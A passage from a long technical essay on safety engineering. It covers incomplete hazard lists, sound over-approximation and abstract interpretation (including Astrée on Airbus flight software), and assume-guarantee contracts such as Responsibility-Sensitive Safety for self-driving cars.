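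Twenty-two incidents are too few for a precise percentage, but the type of omission is informative. A missed dose is easy to foresee, and a HAZOP team would have found it at once by applying "no" to "dose". The hospitals' database already contained the reports, so either a different method or a search of existing records could have filled the gap in the teams' list. Staff also sometimes produce no list at all. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in children's and adolescents' hospital care in which staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA and completed eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the others.

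Stevens (1992) suggests a check that comes closer to measuring the share of the risk that a hazard list covers. After a HAZOP, engineers add up the losses they would expect from the accidents on their list and compare the total with past losses. If the expected total is much lower, the list is missing something important. This works for storage depots, which have a long history of losses, but not for a new kind of machine, which has no such history.

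Nuclear engineers publicly disputed this in the 1970s. Norman Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used fault trees and similar diagrams to estimate how often a reactor core would melt and how many people would die. Critics asked how anyone could know that the trees included every important sequence of failures. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group accepted that nobody can prove such trees complete, and thought analysts should instead aim for reasonable assurance that whatever they left out adds little to the risk. That is the right target, but the robot's fault tree shows how hard it is to meet, since nobody can tell from the tree itself how much risk the omitted failures add.

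### Keeping the list open after release

Later standards treat gaps in the hazard list as something to manage. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and Koopman and Widen observe that it rests on the implicit assumption that a vehicle will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, because the specification was incomplete or the sensors weren't good enough. It separates the hazardous scenarios engineers know about from those they don't, and calls for testing and analysis to move scenarios from the second group to the first until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard therefore allows for an incomplete list, but it still depends on engineers being able to make the list complete enough before release.

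UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, goes further. It contains long lists of prompts to make engineers consider unusual conditions, and it addresses the vehicle's total risk instead of one hazard at a time. It also requires manufacturers to track safety indicators in operation and use what they learn to revise the design.

Whether such feedback works depends heavily on the number of machines. Engineers need about 300,000 hours of operation to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. One robot working 4,000 hours a year would take 75 years to reach that total, while a fleet of 1,000 would take less than a month. The owner of a large fleet would soon learn about the wet floor from field data, though that data might come from an injury rather than a near miss.

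Safety cases also address the possibility that a hazard list is incomplete. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for autonomous systems in which "the hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios" is a separate claim. Engineers have to support it with evidence such as review minutes, simulation results and incident reports. They also record *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues include the defeater that nobody can identify all hazardous events, and suggest weakening it with simulations that search for possible accident sequences. They concede that completeness is hard to demonstrate, but stating it as a claim gives reviewers something specific to challenge.

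A gap can also persist because someone notices a hazard but doesn't mention it. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, imagine a junior engineer at a safety meeting who worries that a pilot will have too many tasks during a test flight but keeps quiet because of inexperience. They reviewed more than 30 safety-related topics and compiled a reference list of possible causes, from fatigue to corrosion, along with a way to record and track unconfirmed suspicions. They warn against relying too much on the list, because it can't contain every cause.

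One method for automated driving even includes an argument that its list will eventually be complete. In *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) collect factors associated with a higher risk of accidents, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car. Engineers search traffic recordings for dangerous encounters. If no known factor explains an encounter, they add the new factor to the list. As unexplained encounters become rarer, they conclude that the list is nearly complete.

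The argument rests on the stated assumptions that there are finitely many such factors and that each leaves recognisable traces in data. Westhofen and colleagues do not make a closed-world assumption about a single scene. If the sensors detect nobody, their software doesn't infer that nobody is there, since the sensors might have failed to recognise a person in a carnival costume. They make the assumption later, when they infer that few factors remain once no new ones are being found. That inference can miss a factor too rare to appear in the recordings, because the data would look the same if the factor didn't exist.

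### The open-world objection

Koopman and Widen think it is wrong to assume that a hazard list for vehicles on public roads is nearly complete. They worry about a *heavy tail*, a very large number of hazards that are each extremely rare but together account for much of the risk. Engineers can't list them all before release, and new ones appear as roads, vehicles and habits change.

Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, generalize the objection. Engineers have to divide the world into conditions that matter to the vehicle and conditions that don't, or they would never finish the specification. But anything physically possible can happen, so every division is wrong somewhere. Even on a motorway, the simplest case, a cyclist may appear although the law forbids it.

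Koopman and Widen support their case with incidents involving robotaxis. In one, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The company presented this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen consider it highly problematic to move a vehicle before locating an injured person it has just struck. A rule against doing so would have covered this case even if nobody had listed that exact sequence of events.

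Koopman and Widen propose something close to this. They define safety as satisfying a set of constraints, only one of which is reducing the risk from known hazards. They remove the phrase that limits a safety case to "a given environment", so that a manufacturer remains responsible when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. They also include feedback from the field in the definition of "safety engineering". The new definitions don't provide a way for a vehicle to detect that it has left those conditions, which Koopman and Widen acknowledge is difficult. For example, a system trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothes may fail to recognise a construction worker as a person, and so not detect that anything is wrong.

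Engineers who defend hazard lists can reply that a list doesn't have to be complete, as long as it improves faster than unforeseen hazards appear. Commercial aviation seems to show that this is possible. Investigators establish why an aircraft crashed, manufacturers and regulators change designs and procedures, and fatal accidents per flight are now far rarer than in the 1960s. It is hard to say how much hazard lists contributed, since engines, radar and training improved over the same period. Potts and colleagues note the same difficulty in hospitals, where even an actual improvement in safety would be hard to trace to hazard analysis alone.

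The reply also depends on how the unlisted risk is distributed. If unlisted causes add up to 10⁻⁵ accidents per robot per hour, a fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would have about 40 such accidents a year. If the wet floor is the only unlisted cause, engineers will identify it after a few accidents and can remove nearly all of the risk. If the same total comes from 10,000 causes, each at 10⁻⁹ per hour, almost every accident will have a new cause. Even if engineers fixed each one perfectly, a year's work would eliminate about 40 causes and reduce the risk by 0.4%. The number of causes is finite in both cases, so the finiteness assumption of Westhofen and colleagues doesn't determine how quickly engineers can reduce the risk.

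Nobody knows which case better describes a city street, and past success is only a partial guide. Pilots and drivers have always dealt with much of what the engineers left off their lists. Koopman and Widen argue that removing the attentive human operator changes this, because the machine must now handle those situations itself. The falling accident rates that engineers cite come from hazard lists combined with people who could improvise, so they are weaker evidence that a list alone will make a robot safe.

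## The case for covering everything that has not been ruled out

A cautious bound on the brakes can protect against a wet floor that nobody listed as a hazard. Suppose a robot driving at 2 m/s detects a crate 3 m away in an otherwise empty corridor. It covers 1 m while it reacts, which leaves 2 m for braking, so it needs a deceleration of at least 1 m/s². Instead of assuming that the brakes deliver 2 m/s², the designers can let the deceleration take any value from 1 m/s² upwards, varying from moment to moment, and still prove that the robot stops in time. The proof then covers water, worn tyres and heavy loads, even though none of them is in the model, as long as the deceleration never falls below 1 m/s².

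Sound over-approximation generalises this idea. The designers bound what can happen to the robot without having to name the causes.

### Why a larger set is enough

Let R be the set of states that the real system can reach, S a larger set that the model allows, and B the set of forbidden states. The whole method rests on one short theorem:

If R ⊆ S and S ∩ B = ∅, then R ∩ B = ∅.

To prove it, suppose the real system could reach a forbidden state. That state would be in R, and therefore in S. It would also be in B, but S and B share no states. So the system cannot reach a forbidden state.

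The converse of the theorem is false because S may contain a forbidden state that lies outside R, which is how false alarms arise. In practice, the hard part is showing that R ⊆ S when the system has far too many states to list.

### Abstract interpretation

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general way to do this for computer programs, called *abstract interpretation*. An analyser carries out the program's steps on simple descriptions of sets of states instead of on individual states. A common description is an interval. If a variable x might be 0, 2 or 4, the analyser records only that x lies in [0, 4].

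The *abstraction map* α takes a set of states to its description, and the *concretisation map* γ takes a description to the set of all states that fit it. In the example, α({0, 2, 4}) = [0, 4] and γ([0, 4]) = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, so going from the set to its description and back adds 1 and 3. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) states the basic requirement as C ⊆ γ(α(C)) for every set C, which means that abstraction may add states but must never lose one.

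Each step F of the program also needs a counterpart F♯ that works on descriptions. The counterpart is sound if, for every description z,

F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F♯(z))

In words, running the real step on any state that fits z must give only results that fit the description F♯ produces from z. If the step adds 2 to x, a sound counterpart turns [0, 4] into [2, 6]. Returning [0, 100] would also be sound, though not very useful. Returning [2, 5] would be unsound, because x can be 6. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, impose this condition on every program statement their analyser handles. If each step is sound and the first description covers all the starting states, the descriptions cover every state the program reaches, however many steps it takes.

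Loops need separate treatment because a program may repeat them any number of times. Let F(E) now be the set of states in which the program first reaches the loop, and all states that one pass through the loop can produce from a state in E. A *fixed point* is a set E with F(E) = E. The smallest fixed point is exactly the set of states that can occur at the head of the loop.

An analyser only needs to find a description z such that γ(F♯(z)) ⊆ γ(z), not this exact set. Since F♯ covers the starting states and the results of every pass, such a z is an invariant, like the one Mitsch and colleagues use for their robot.

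We can look for z by applying F♯ repeatedly until nothing changes, but an interval can keep growing forever. *Widening* forces the process to end. Miné, in *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, requires that the result include both descriptions it combines and that repeated widening stop changing the result after finitely many steps. For intervals, the standard rule replaces any bound that has moved outwards with plus or minus infinity and keeps the others.

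Widening often overshoots, so the analyser then applies F♯ a few more times to shrink the result. This step, called *narrowing*, is safe because the true set R is a fixed point of F. If R fits z, then R = F(R) ⊆ F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F♯(z)), so R also fits the new description F♯(z).

### A loop that adds two

Consider a program that sets a whole number x to 0 and adds 2 for as long as x is below 10. At the head of the loop x takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the program leaves the loop with x equal to 10. An interval analysis proceeds as follows:

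| Stage | Description of x | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] | x is 0 |
| After one pass | [0, 2] | x is 0 or 2 |
| Widening | [0, ∞) | The upper bound moved |
| Narrowing | [0, 11] | Only values up to 9 enter the loop, and 9 + 2 = 11 |
| On leaving the loop | [10, 11] | x is no longer below 10 |

Suppose the program's author claims that x is at most 10 at the end. The claim is true, but the interval contains 11, so the analyser raises a false alarm.

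The alarm arises because an interval cannot exclude the odd numbers between its ends, not because of widening. Without widening, the analyser would go from [0, 2] to [0, 10] by raising the upper bound in steps of 2. But [0, 10] contains 9, which passes the test and becomes 11, so the next interval would still be [0, 11].

The analyser can fix this by also recording whether x is even or odd. x starts even, and adding 2 keeps it even. The only even number in [10, 11] is 10, so the analyser can now prove the claim. Parity alone would not have been enough, because it places no upper limit on x.

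In harder cases the analyser has to relate one variable to another. Miné describes a program that sets x to 0 and then five times adds or subtracts 1 at random. The result is always an odd number from −5 to 5, which an interval and a parity together describe exactly. Yet an analysis that tracks only the interval and parity of x cannot find this result, because x is sometimes even and sometimes odd within the loop, and the analysis cannot rule out that each pass moves x further from 0. The analyser must also relate x to the loop counter i, which starts at 1. At the start of every pass, x + i is odd and x lies between −(i − 1) and i − 1. Analyses that track such relations are more precise, but they take more time and memory.

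### Refinement guided by counterexamples

In the first example, a person noticed that parity would help. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* automates this step. For the loop that adds 2, it would work like this:

1. The verifier fails to prove that x is at most 10 and produces a counterexample, in which x is 9, passes the test, becomes 11 and leaves the loop.
2. It checks whether the real program can follow this path. The program can't, because x starts at 0 and increases by 2, so it is never 9. (If the program could follow the path, the verifier would have found a real error.)
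3. It looks for a distinction that excludes the false counterexample, such as the one between even and odd numbers.
4. It adds this distinction to the abstract model and tries the proof again.

The choice in step 3 greatly affects how many rounds the verifier needs. If it excluded only the number 9, the next counterexample would go from 7 to 9 to 11, and the one after that would start from 5. In this small loop, the verifier would run out of odd numbers after five rounds. With a limit of a billion instead of 10, it could need half a billion rounds.

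Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, report that Microsoft has used the method successfully to check Windows device drivers, but that the refinement sometimes never ends and can require a lot of computation. They describe an early attempt by Pulina and Tacchella to verify a neural network with only three neurons in its hidden layer, where making the description ten times as precise made the resulting problem a hundred times as large.

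Refinement makes the description more precise without making it unsound, because the verifier removes 9 only after proving that x is never 9. A designer who relies on default closure might remove 9 because nobody had mentioned it.

### Code the verifier cannot see

Programs often call code that the verifier cannot examine, such as a library supplied only in compiled form. The cautious approach is to assume that, after the call, every variable the unknown code could reach may have any value. In verification tools, this operation is called *havoc*. Mitsch and colleagues similarly assume that a moving obstacle may head in any direction.

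Unlimited havoc makes most proofs impossible. Suppose a robot's program sets its speed limit to 1.4 m/s and then calls a routine that records the robot's position. Under unlimited havoc, the limit could have any value after the call, so the verifier can no longer prove that the robot will drive slowly enough. A *modifies clause* solves this by listing the variables that the routine may change. If the clause lists only the position record, the verifier applies havoc to that record and keeps the speed limit at 1.4 m/s.

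When the verifier has the routine's source code, it can prove the clause by checking that every assignment in the routine changes a listed variable and that every routine called from it has a clause that stays within the list. Without the source code, the clause is only an assumption. A faulty routine might write past the end of the position record and overwrite the speed limit, and the proof would not cover this.

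A modifies clause also answers the frame problem by default closure, since it implies that everything not on the list stays the same. If the verifier has checked all the code, this closure is as justified as assuming that an airline's list of its own flights is complete. If someone has merely written the clause down, a proof that otherwise covers every case relies on an unproved closure.

In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe both practices in an analysis of flight software at Airbus. The analyser had no access to the code of the sine and cosine functions, so they replaced each with a function that may return any number from −1 to 1. The replacements over-approximate the returned value but change no other variable, so the proof assumes the real functions don't either. They also rewrote some assembly-language routines in C and removed others. They stated a range for each of the program's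 inputs and a maximum of 3.6 million passes through its main loop, which would take 10 hours at one pass every 10 ms.

Sometimes one tool can prove what another assumes. Urban and Miné describe how aircraft makers combine tools in this way. One tool checks individual functions on the assumption that no calculation overflows and no pointer is invalid, and Astrée proves this for the whole program. A verified compiler then guarantees that the machine code behaves like the source code, provided the source contains no undefined operations, which Astrée also proves. No such tool can prove that the aircraft's sensors stay within their stated ranges.

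### Sound abstractions of the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to world models. Let f be the detailed dynamics of a system, meaning the rule for how its state changes in one step, and let g be the dynamics of a coarser model. Let a be the relation that connects each detailed state with the coarse states that describe it. The coarse model is a *sound abstraction* if

f ∘ a ≼ a ∘ g

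where each side reads from left to right and ≼ means roughly "allows nothing beyond". On the left, the system takes a detailed step and someone then describes the result coarsely. On the right, someone describes the state coarsely first and the coarse model then takes a step. Every outcome on the left must be among those that the right side allows.

Suppose a coarse model records only which 10 cm section of the corridor the robot is in, and the robot moves 4 cm per step. A robot at 1.28 m moves to 1.32 m and enters the next section, while one at 1.21 m moves to 1.25 m and stays in the same section. The coarse model cannot distinguish these two robots, so it has to allow both outcomes, which makes it nondeterministic even though the detailed model isn't. No single probability of entering the next section is right for both robots, which is one reason to let a world model return a set of probability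 distributions.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5 and reserve level 4 for models formally verified as sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics. They call this approach very ambitious and expect the amount of computation to be a major obstacle. They suggest building such models in layers, as scientists do when they describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

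The laws of physics can show that each step in a soundness proof is sound, but they cannot establish that the first description covers the actual starting state, which the proof also needs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to people, which depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. Even a perfect abstraction of physics would therefore leave an empirical claim in the argument.

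### Astrée and the Airbus flight software

Astrée is the best evidence that over-approximation can work on an industrial scale. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing it in November 2001, according to the university's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The tool tries to prove that a C program never has a run-time error, such as dividing by zero, producing a number too large to store or reading beyond the end of an array.

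Blanchet and colleagues started with a program that had run for ten years without such an error, so they could presume every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back to their causes and improved the analyser until the alarms disappeared. On their main test program, which had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables, their improvements cut the false alarms from 1,200 to 11, or to 3 on some versions of the program. In November 2003, Astrée analysed the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, in 80 minutes and raised no alarms. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380 before its first flight in April 2005.

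Most of the improvement came from descriptions suited to flight control. Flight-control programs often repeatedly replace a variable with a fraction of itself plus a constant, for example 0.9x + 35. If x starts between 0 and 350, it stays there. Ordinary widening raises the upper bound to infinity, and narrowing cannot lower it, because 0.9 times infinity is still infinite. Blanchet and colleagues instead raise the bound to the next number on a fixed list. If the list contains 1,000, the analysis settles there, because 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 is 935, which is below 1,000. This bound is loose but low enough to prove that x never overflows.

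Intervals also overestimate the output of digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining new readings with old ones. Souyris and Delmas report in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that a special description for filters removed all the false alarms this caused.

Delmas and Souyris show what this work looks like for engineers who did not build the tool. Their program had about 200,000 lines, and the first analysis gave 467 alarms. Many came from a small routine that the analyser handled badly, in one case calculating an output range 200 times as wide as the input range. The tool's developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms. Most of these came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between neighbouring entries. The analyser considered all positions at once and could not exclude a difference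 of zero. When the engineers set it to analyse each position separately, 11 alarms remained.

At least one of the 11 alarms was real. The program checked that two hardware registers each held a value of at least 25 and then divided by their sum. But it read the registers again for the division, and by then both could have changed to zero. The engineers eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

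The engineers had to resolve every alarm, because one error can hide another. In an example from Delmas and Souyris, a program writes to position i of a four-entry array, where i lies between 0 and 10. Astrée reports this and continues with only the harmless cases, in which i is at most 3. It therefore doesn't warn about a later division by x, even though an out-of-bounds write could have set x to zero. The absence of a second alarm doesn't show that the division is safe until the engineers have resolved the first.

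Astrée has also handled larger programs of the same kind. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports that Astrée analyzed 380,000 lines of flight control code in ten and a half hours with no false alarms. These accounts come from the tool's developers and from Airbus, its main industrial user, but the results are specific enough to be convincing.

They are also narrow. Astrée proves that the software will not have a run-time error, not that it will fly the aircraft correctly. The analyser doesn't accept programs that use recursion or request memory while running. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) acknowledges that Astrée cannot analyse most C programs both precisely and efficiently. AstréeA is its successor for programs whose tasks run in parallel. After four years, AstréeA could analyse an Airbus program of 1.6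 million lines but still raised many alarms, according to *INS*, a page from the French national research agency (ANR).

### Generating sound analysers automatically

Specialising an analyser takes years of expert work, much of it spent on finding abstract steps that are both sound and precise. Gu and colleagues have tried to automate this with large language models, for analysers that verify neural networks. Their system repeats a cycle:

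1. A language model proposes several candidate rules for one operation in the network.
2. A program checks their syntax and types, and a second model repairs mistakes.
3. An automatic prover tests whether each candidate is sound for every possible description. If it isn't, the prover returns a counterexample.
4. The system scores how far each candidate is from being sound. It gives the best one and its counterexample to the language model for the next attempt.

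One test case is HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 up to −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays at 1 from there. The rule has to supply straight lines that bound the function from above and below. The line that joins the function's values at the two ends of the input range can fail as an upper bound. If the input lies between −1 and 4, this line has a height of about 0.87 at 3, where the function is already 1. The prover would reject this bound because it excludes values the function can take.

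Gu and colleagues report that their system matches hand-written rules for common operations and finds sound, precise rules for some complex operations that had none in the published literature. The safety of the result doesn't depend on trusting the language model, because the prover checks every rule. A bad model just wastes time. However, the prover guarantees only that the rule covers the mathematical function. Urban and Miné warn that many exact verifiers for neural networks calculate with ideal real numbers, although the networks run with rounded ones.

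### Why some safe programs remain unproved

No sound verifier can prove every safe program safe, however much it is refined. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No algorithm can determine for every program whether it divides by zero. Adding a division by zero to the end of a program P that contains no division produces a program that divides by zero exactly when P finishes. An algorithm that could always detect division by zero could therefore also determine whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, and the same holds for programs without division.

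Giving the verifier unlimited time would not help. Suppose a sound verifier eventually found a proof for every safe program. Anyone could then run the verifier and the program side by side. If the program is safe, the verifier will eventually prove it, and if not, the program will eventually divide by zero. One of the two always happens, so this procedure would decide the question for every program, which is impossible. (Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but they have far too many possible states to check one by one.)

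Urban and Miné conclude that every tool needs human help, handles only some programs, or fails to prove some safe programs safe. The theorem doesn't imply that people need any of the programs a tool fails to prove safe. Blanchet and colleagues point out that, for any finite collection of programs, an abstraction with no false alarms exists in theory, so the success on the A340 is consistent with the theorem. Designers can also change a program that is hard to verify, and many developers of safety-critical software already avoid recursion and other features that make analysis difficult.

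In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims a broader limit, that no fixed, sound verifier can certify all the compliant interactions with an AI system above any given level of complexity. Hasan encodes each interaction as a string that contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should obey. The string's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

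The theorem behind this claim is correct. For large enough n, a verifier cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. If it could, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, then print its x. That program would be much shorter than n, so K(x) would be less than n, contradicting the proof. Gregory Chaitin proved the same result in 1974 for the statement "K(x) > n" alone.

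But Hasan's conclusion doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only P(x), not that x is complex. Suppose the policy requires the first binary digit of x to be 0, perhaps because that digit records whether a safety gate is closed. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful. A verifier can certify each one by reading that digit, however complex the rest of the string is.

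Hasan reasonably recommends attaching a separate proof of compliance to each interaction, but a fixed program would still have to check those proofs. Hasan defines a verifier as such a program, so the claimed limit, if real, would defeat the remedy too. For a policy such as a minimum stopping distance, a computer can normally check a single recorded interaction by direct calculation. Rice's theorem applies to the harder task of proving something about everything a program might do.

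## The case for stating assumptions and checking them in operation

The robot whose brakes are assumed to deliver at least 1 m/s² is provably safe on a wet floor, but not on one so slippery that braking falls below that limit. Its designers could lower the limit, which would cover more floors but slow the robot down. Or they could keep the limit, state it as an assumption of the proof, and have the robot check during operation whether it still holds.

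A *stated assumption* of this kind combines the two policies. The proof covers every possibility within the limit, as sound over-approximation requires, and no longer applies beyond it. Default closure also leaves possibilities out, but here the designers know where the limit is and can watch for the robot crossing it.

### Contracts and operating conditions

Engineers often express such a proof as an *assume-guarantee contract*, which pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G about what the component does. If C is the set of the component's possible behaviours, and A and G are the sets of behaviours that satisfy the assumption and the guarantee, the component meets the contract when

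C ∩ A ⊆ G

Whenever the surroundings satisfy the assumption A, the component satisfies the guarantee G. For the robot at the blind doorway, A is that anyone who steps out is at least 3 m away and walks no faster than 1.5 m/s. G is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. The robot meets this contract when it travels at 1.4 m/s but not at 2 m/s.

One component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption, as in the chain of tools that aircraft makers use. This reasoning can fail when the dependence is circular. If the controller is safe only while the brakes work, and the brakes work only while the controller doesn't overheat them, both can fail together without breaking either contract. Circular reasoning is sound if each guarantee depends on the other only at earlier moments, because engineers can then argue step by step from a safe start.

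A contract requires nothing of the component when its assumption A is false. If A can never be true, for example because it requires people to walk both slower than 1.5 m/s and faster than 2 m/s, every robot meets the contract, including one with no brakes. Reviewers therefore have to check that A can be true, and then how often it is.

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work, such as certain types of road, speeds and weather. For the delivery robot, it might be level indoor corridors with dry floors. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car. They want monitors to check that the car is still within its domain and to hand over to a backup system if it isn't. They give the backup a smaller safety specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. If it relied on the same assumptions as the main system,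 both would lose their guarantees at the same time.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The idea has had most influence in driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it, and could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. Human drivers manage because they make reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave, and the law expects them to take reasonable care on that basis. RSS turns these assumptions into formulas. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, puts the RSS rules into assume-guarantee form.

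The simplest rule is to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the rear car's response time, a the most it may accelerate during that time, b the least it brakes afterwards, and B the hardest the front car may brake. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and rear braking of 4 m/s².

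1. During the response time the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
2. It then brakes to a stop over another 55.1 m, which makes 65.4 m in all.
3. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, so the rear car can subtract that distance.

| Hardest braking by the front car | Distance the front car covers | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 40.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20.0 m | 45.4 m |
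| 12 m/s² | 16.7 m | 48.7 m |
| Stops instantly | none | 65.4 m |

The last row over-approximates everything the front car could do short of reversing. With cars 5 m long, this assumption would cut lane capacity from about 1,590 cars an hour in the first row to 1,020. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because treating every car ahead as stationary would make normal traffic impossible.

The proof works by induction. A situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than d. Once this happens, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was still safe when the episode began, so the formula ensures that the rear car avoids a collision, and the next episode also starts from a safe gap. When several cars are nearby, each sets an upper limit on the rear car's acceleration, and the rear car must stay within the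 lowest limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that this kind of rule prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion.

If the front car brakes at 12 m/s² and the rear car has kept only the 40.4 m that the 8 m/s² limit requires, the rear car may hit it at about 8 m/s. That happens only if the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes no harder than 4 m/s². If it braked at 4.8 m/s², it would stop in time. Violating an assumption therefore invalidates the proof, but it doesn't make an accident certain.

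Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never *causes* an accident, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. If the rules assume that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 12 m/s², people in both cars can get hurt even though the rear car followed the rules. A lower limit makes the guarantee easier to meet because the guarantee then covers fewer accidents, so it matters who sets the limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should.

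### Who decides what is reasonably foreseeable

IEEE, the international engineering association, published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) defined behaviour as *reasonably foreseeable* if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The working group chose common scenarios, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each scenario and each kind of road user, it decided which aspects of the road user's movement a safety model must include limits on. For example, when a car follows another vehicle, the car's model must include a limit on how hard that vehicle can brake. The scenarios also include pedestrians who cross against the signal, so illegal behaviour can be reasonably foreseeable.

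The slides give these limits as symbols, so developers choose the numbers themselves unless a regulator has done so. A companion document from IEEE (2024) offers guidance on finding and validating the values. In January 2022 the working group knew of only two regulatory precedents. Germany allowed developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives a gap of 45 m in the example. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classed any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

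The choice can matter more than any refinement of the proof. The slides list speeds that earlier studies had measured for pedestrians. For the robot at the doorway, the stopping condition gives a top speed of √(u² + 13) − (1 + u), where u is the person's speed in m/s:

| Assumed limit on the person's speed | Top provable speed of the robot |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, the average at one type of crossing | 1.40 m/s |
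| 1.8 m/s, the fastest walking in a laboratory | 1.23 m/s |
| 4.0 m/s, the fastest jogging in a laboratory | 0.38 m/s |
| 4.6 m/s, the fastest jaywalker in one study | 0.24 m/s |
| 12.4 m/s, the fastest running listed | none |

All of these speeds are possible, and all but the last are ordinary. The definition has no threshold for how rare an event must be before designers may ignore it, so two careful teams could apply it to the same corridor and choose speeds that differ by a factor of three. The working group included carmakers, suppliers, ride-service companies, universities and governments. Its list of member types doesn't include groups that represent pedestrians or cyclists, although the limits describe how these people move.

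According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, the standard also does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. For example, a car could keep the correct distance from every vehicle it detects and still hit one that it failed to detect.

### Comparing sets of assumptions

Designers who could make any of several assumptions need to know which ones the proof requires. An ordinary analyser works with one fixed set of assumptions per run, so covering every combination of n candidate assumptions would take 2ⁿ runs. Rasheed (2026), in *Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions*, describes a way to analyse a program under every combination in a single run.

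An engineer marks the candidate assumptions in the program. At each mark, the analyser keeps two results, one in which it excludes the states that violate the assumption and one in which it ignores the assumption. It labels each result with the choices that led to it. If two results are the same, it merges them and combines their labels. At the end, the engineer can look up the result for any set of assumptions.

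Suppose the robot drives at 1.4 m/s and its designers are considering two possible limits on the gap at first sight and two on the person's speed. The robot needs a gap of 1.19 m plus 1.2 s times the person's speed:

| | Person at up to 1.5 m/s (needs 2.99 m) | Person at up to 3 m/s (needs 4.79 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of at least 3 m | proved | not proved |
| Gap of at least 5 m | proved | proved |

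The designers can now see that a mirror giving the robot a 5 m view would protect people who jog at up to 3 m/s, without slowing the robot. They can also see that the proof needs a limit on the person's speed, whatever the limit on the gap.

Rasheed proves that the result for each set of assumptions matches what the ordinary analyser would have found with just those assumptions, and that it is sound if the ordinary analyser is. The number of labelled results can still grow exponentially. The analyser can limit this growth by merging results that differ, but this produces more false alarms. Rasheed doesn't list a trial on a large program among the contributions, so it isn't clear how often merging would be necessary.

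Rasheed includes a method for finding contradictory sets of assumptions, under which every claim would count as proved. Engineers still have to supply the candidate assumptions, and Rasheed states that the analysis doesn't establish whether any of them holds in reality.

### Checks derived from a proof

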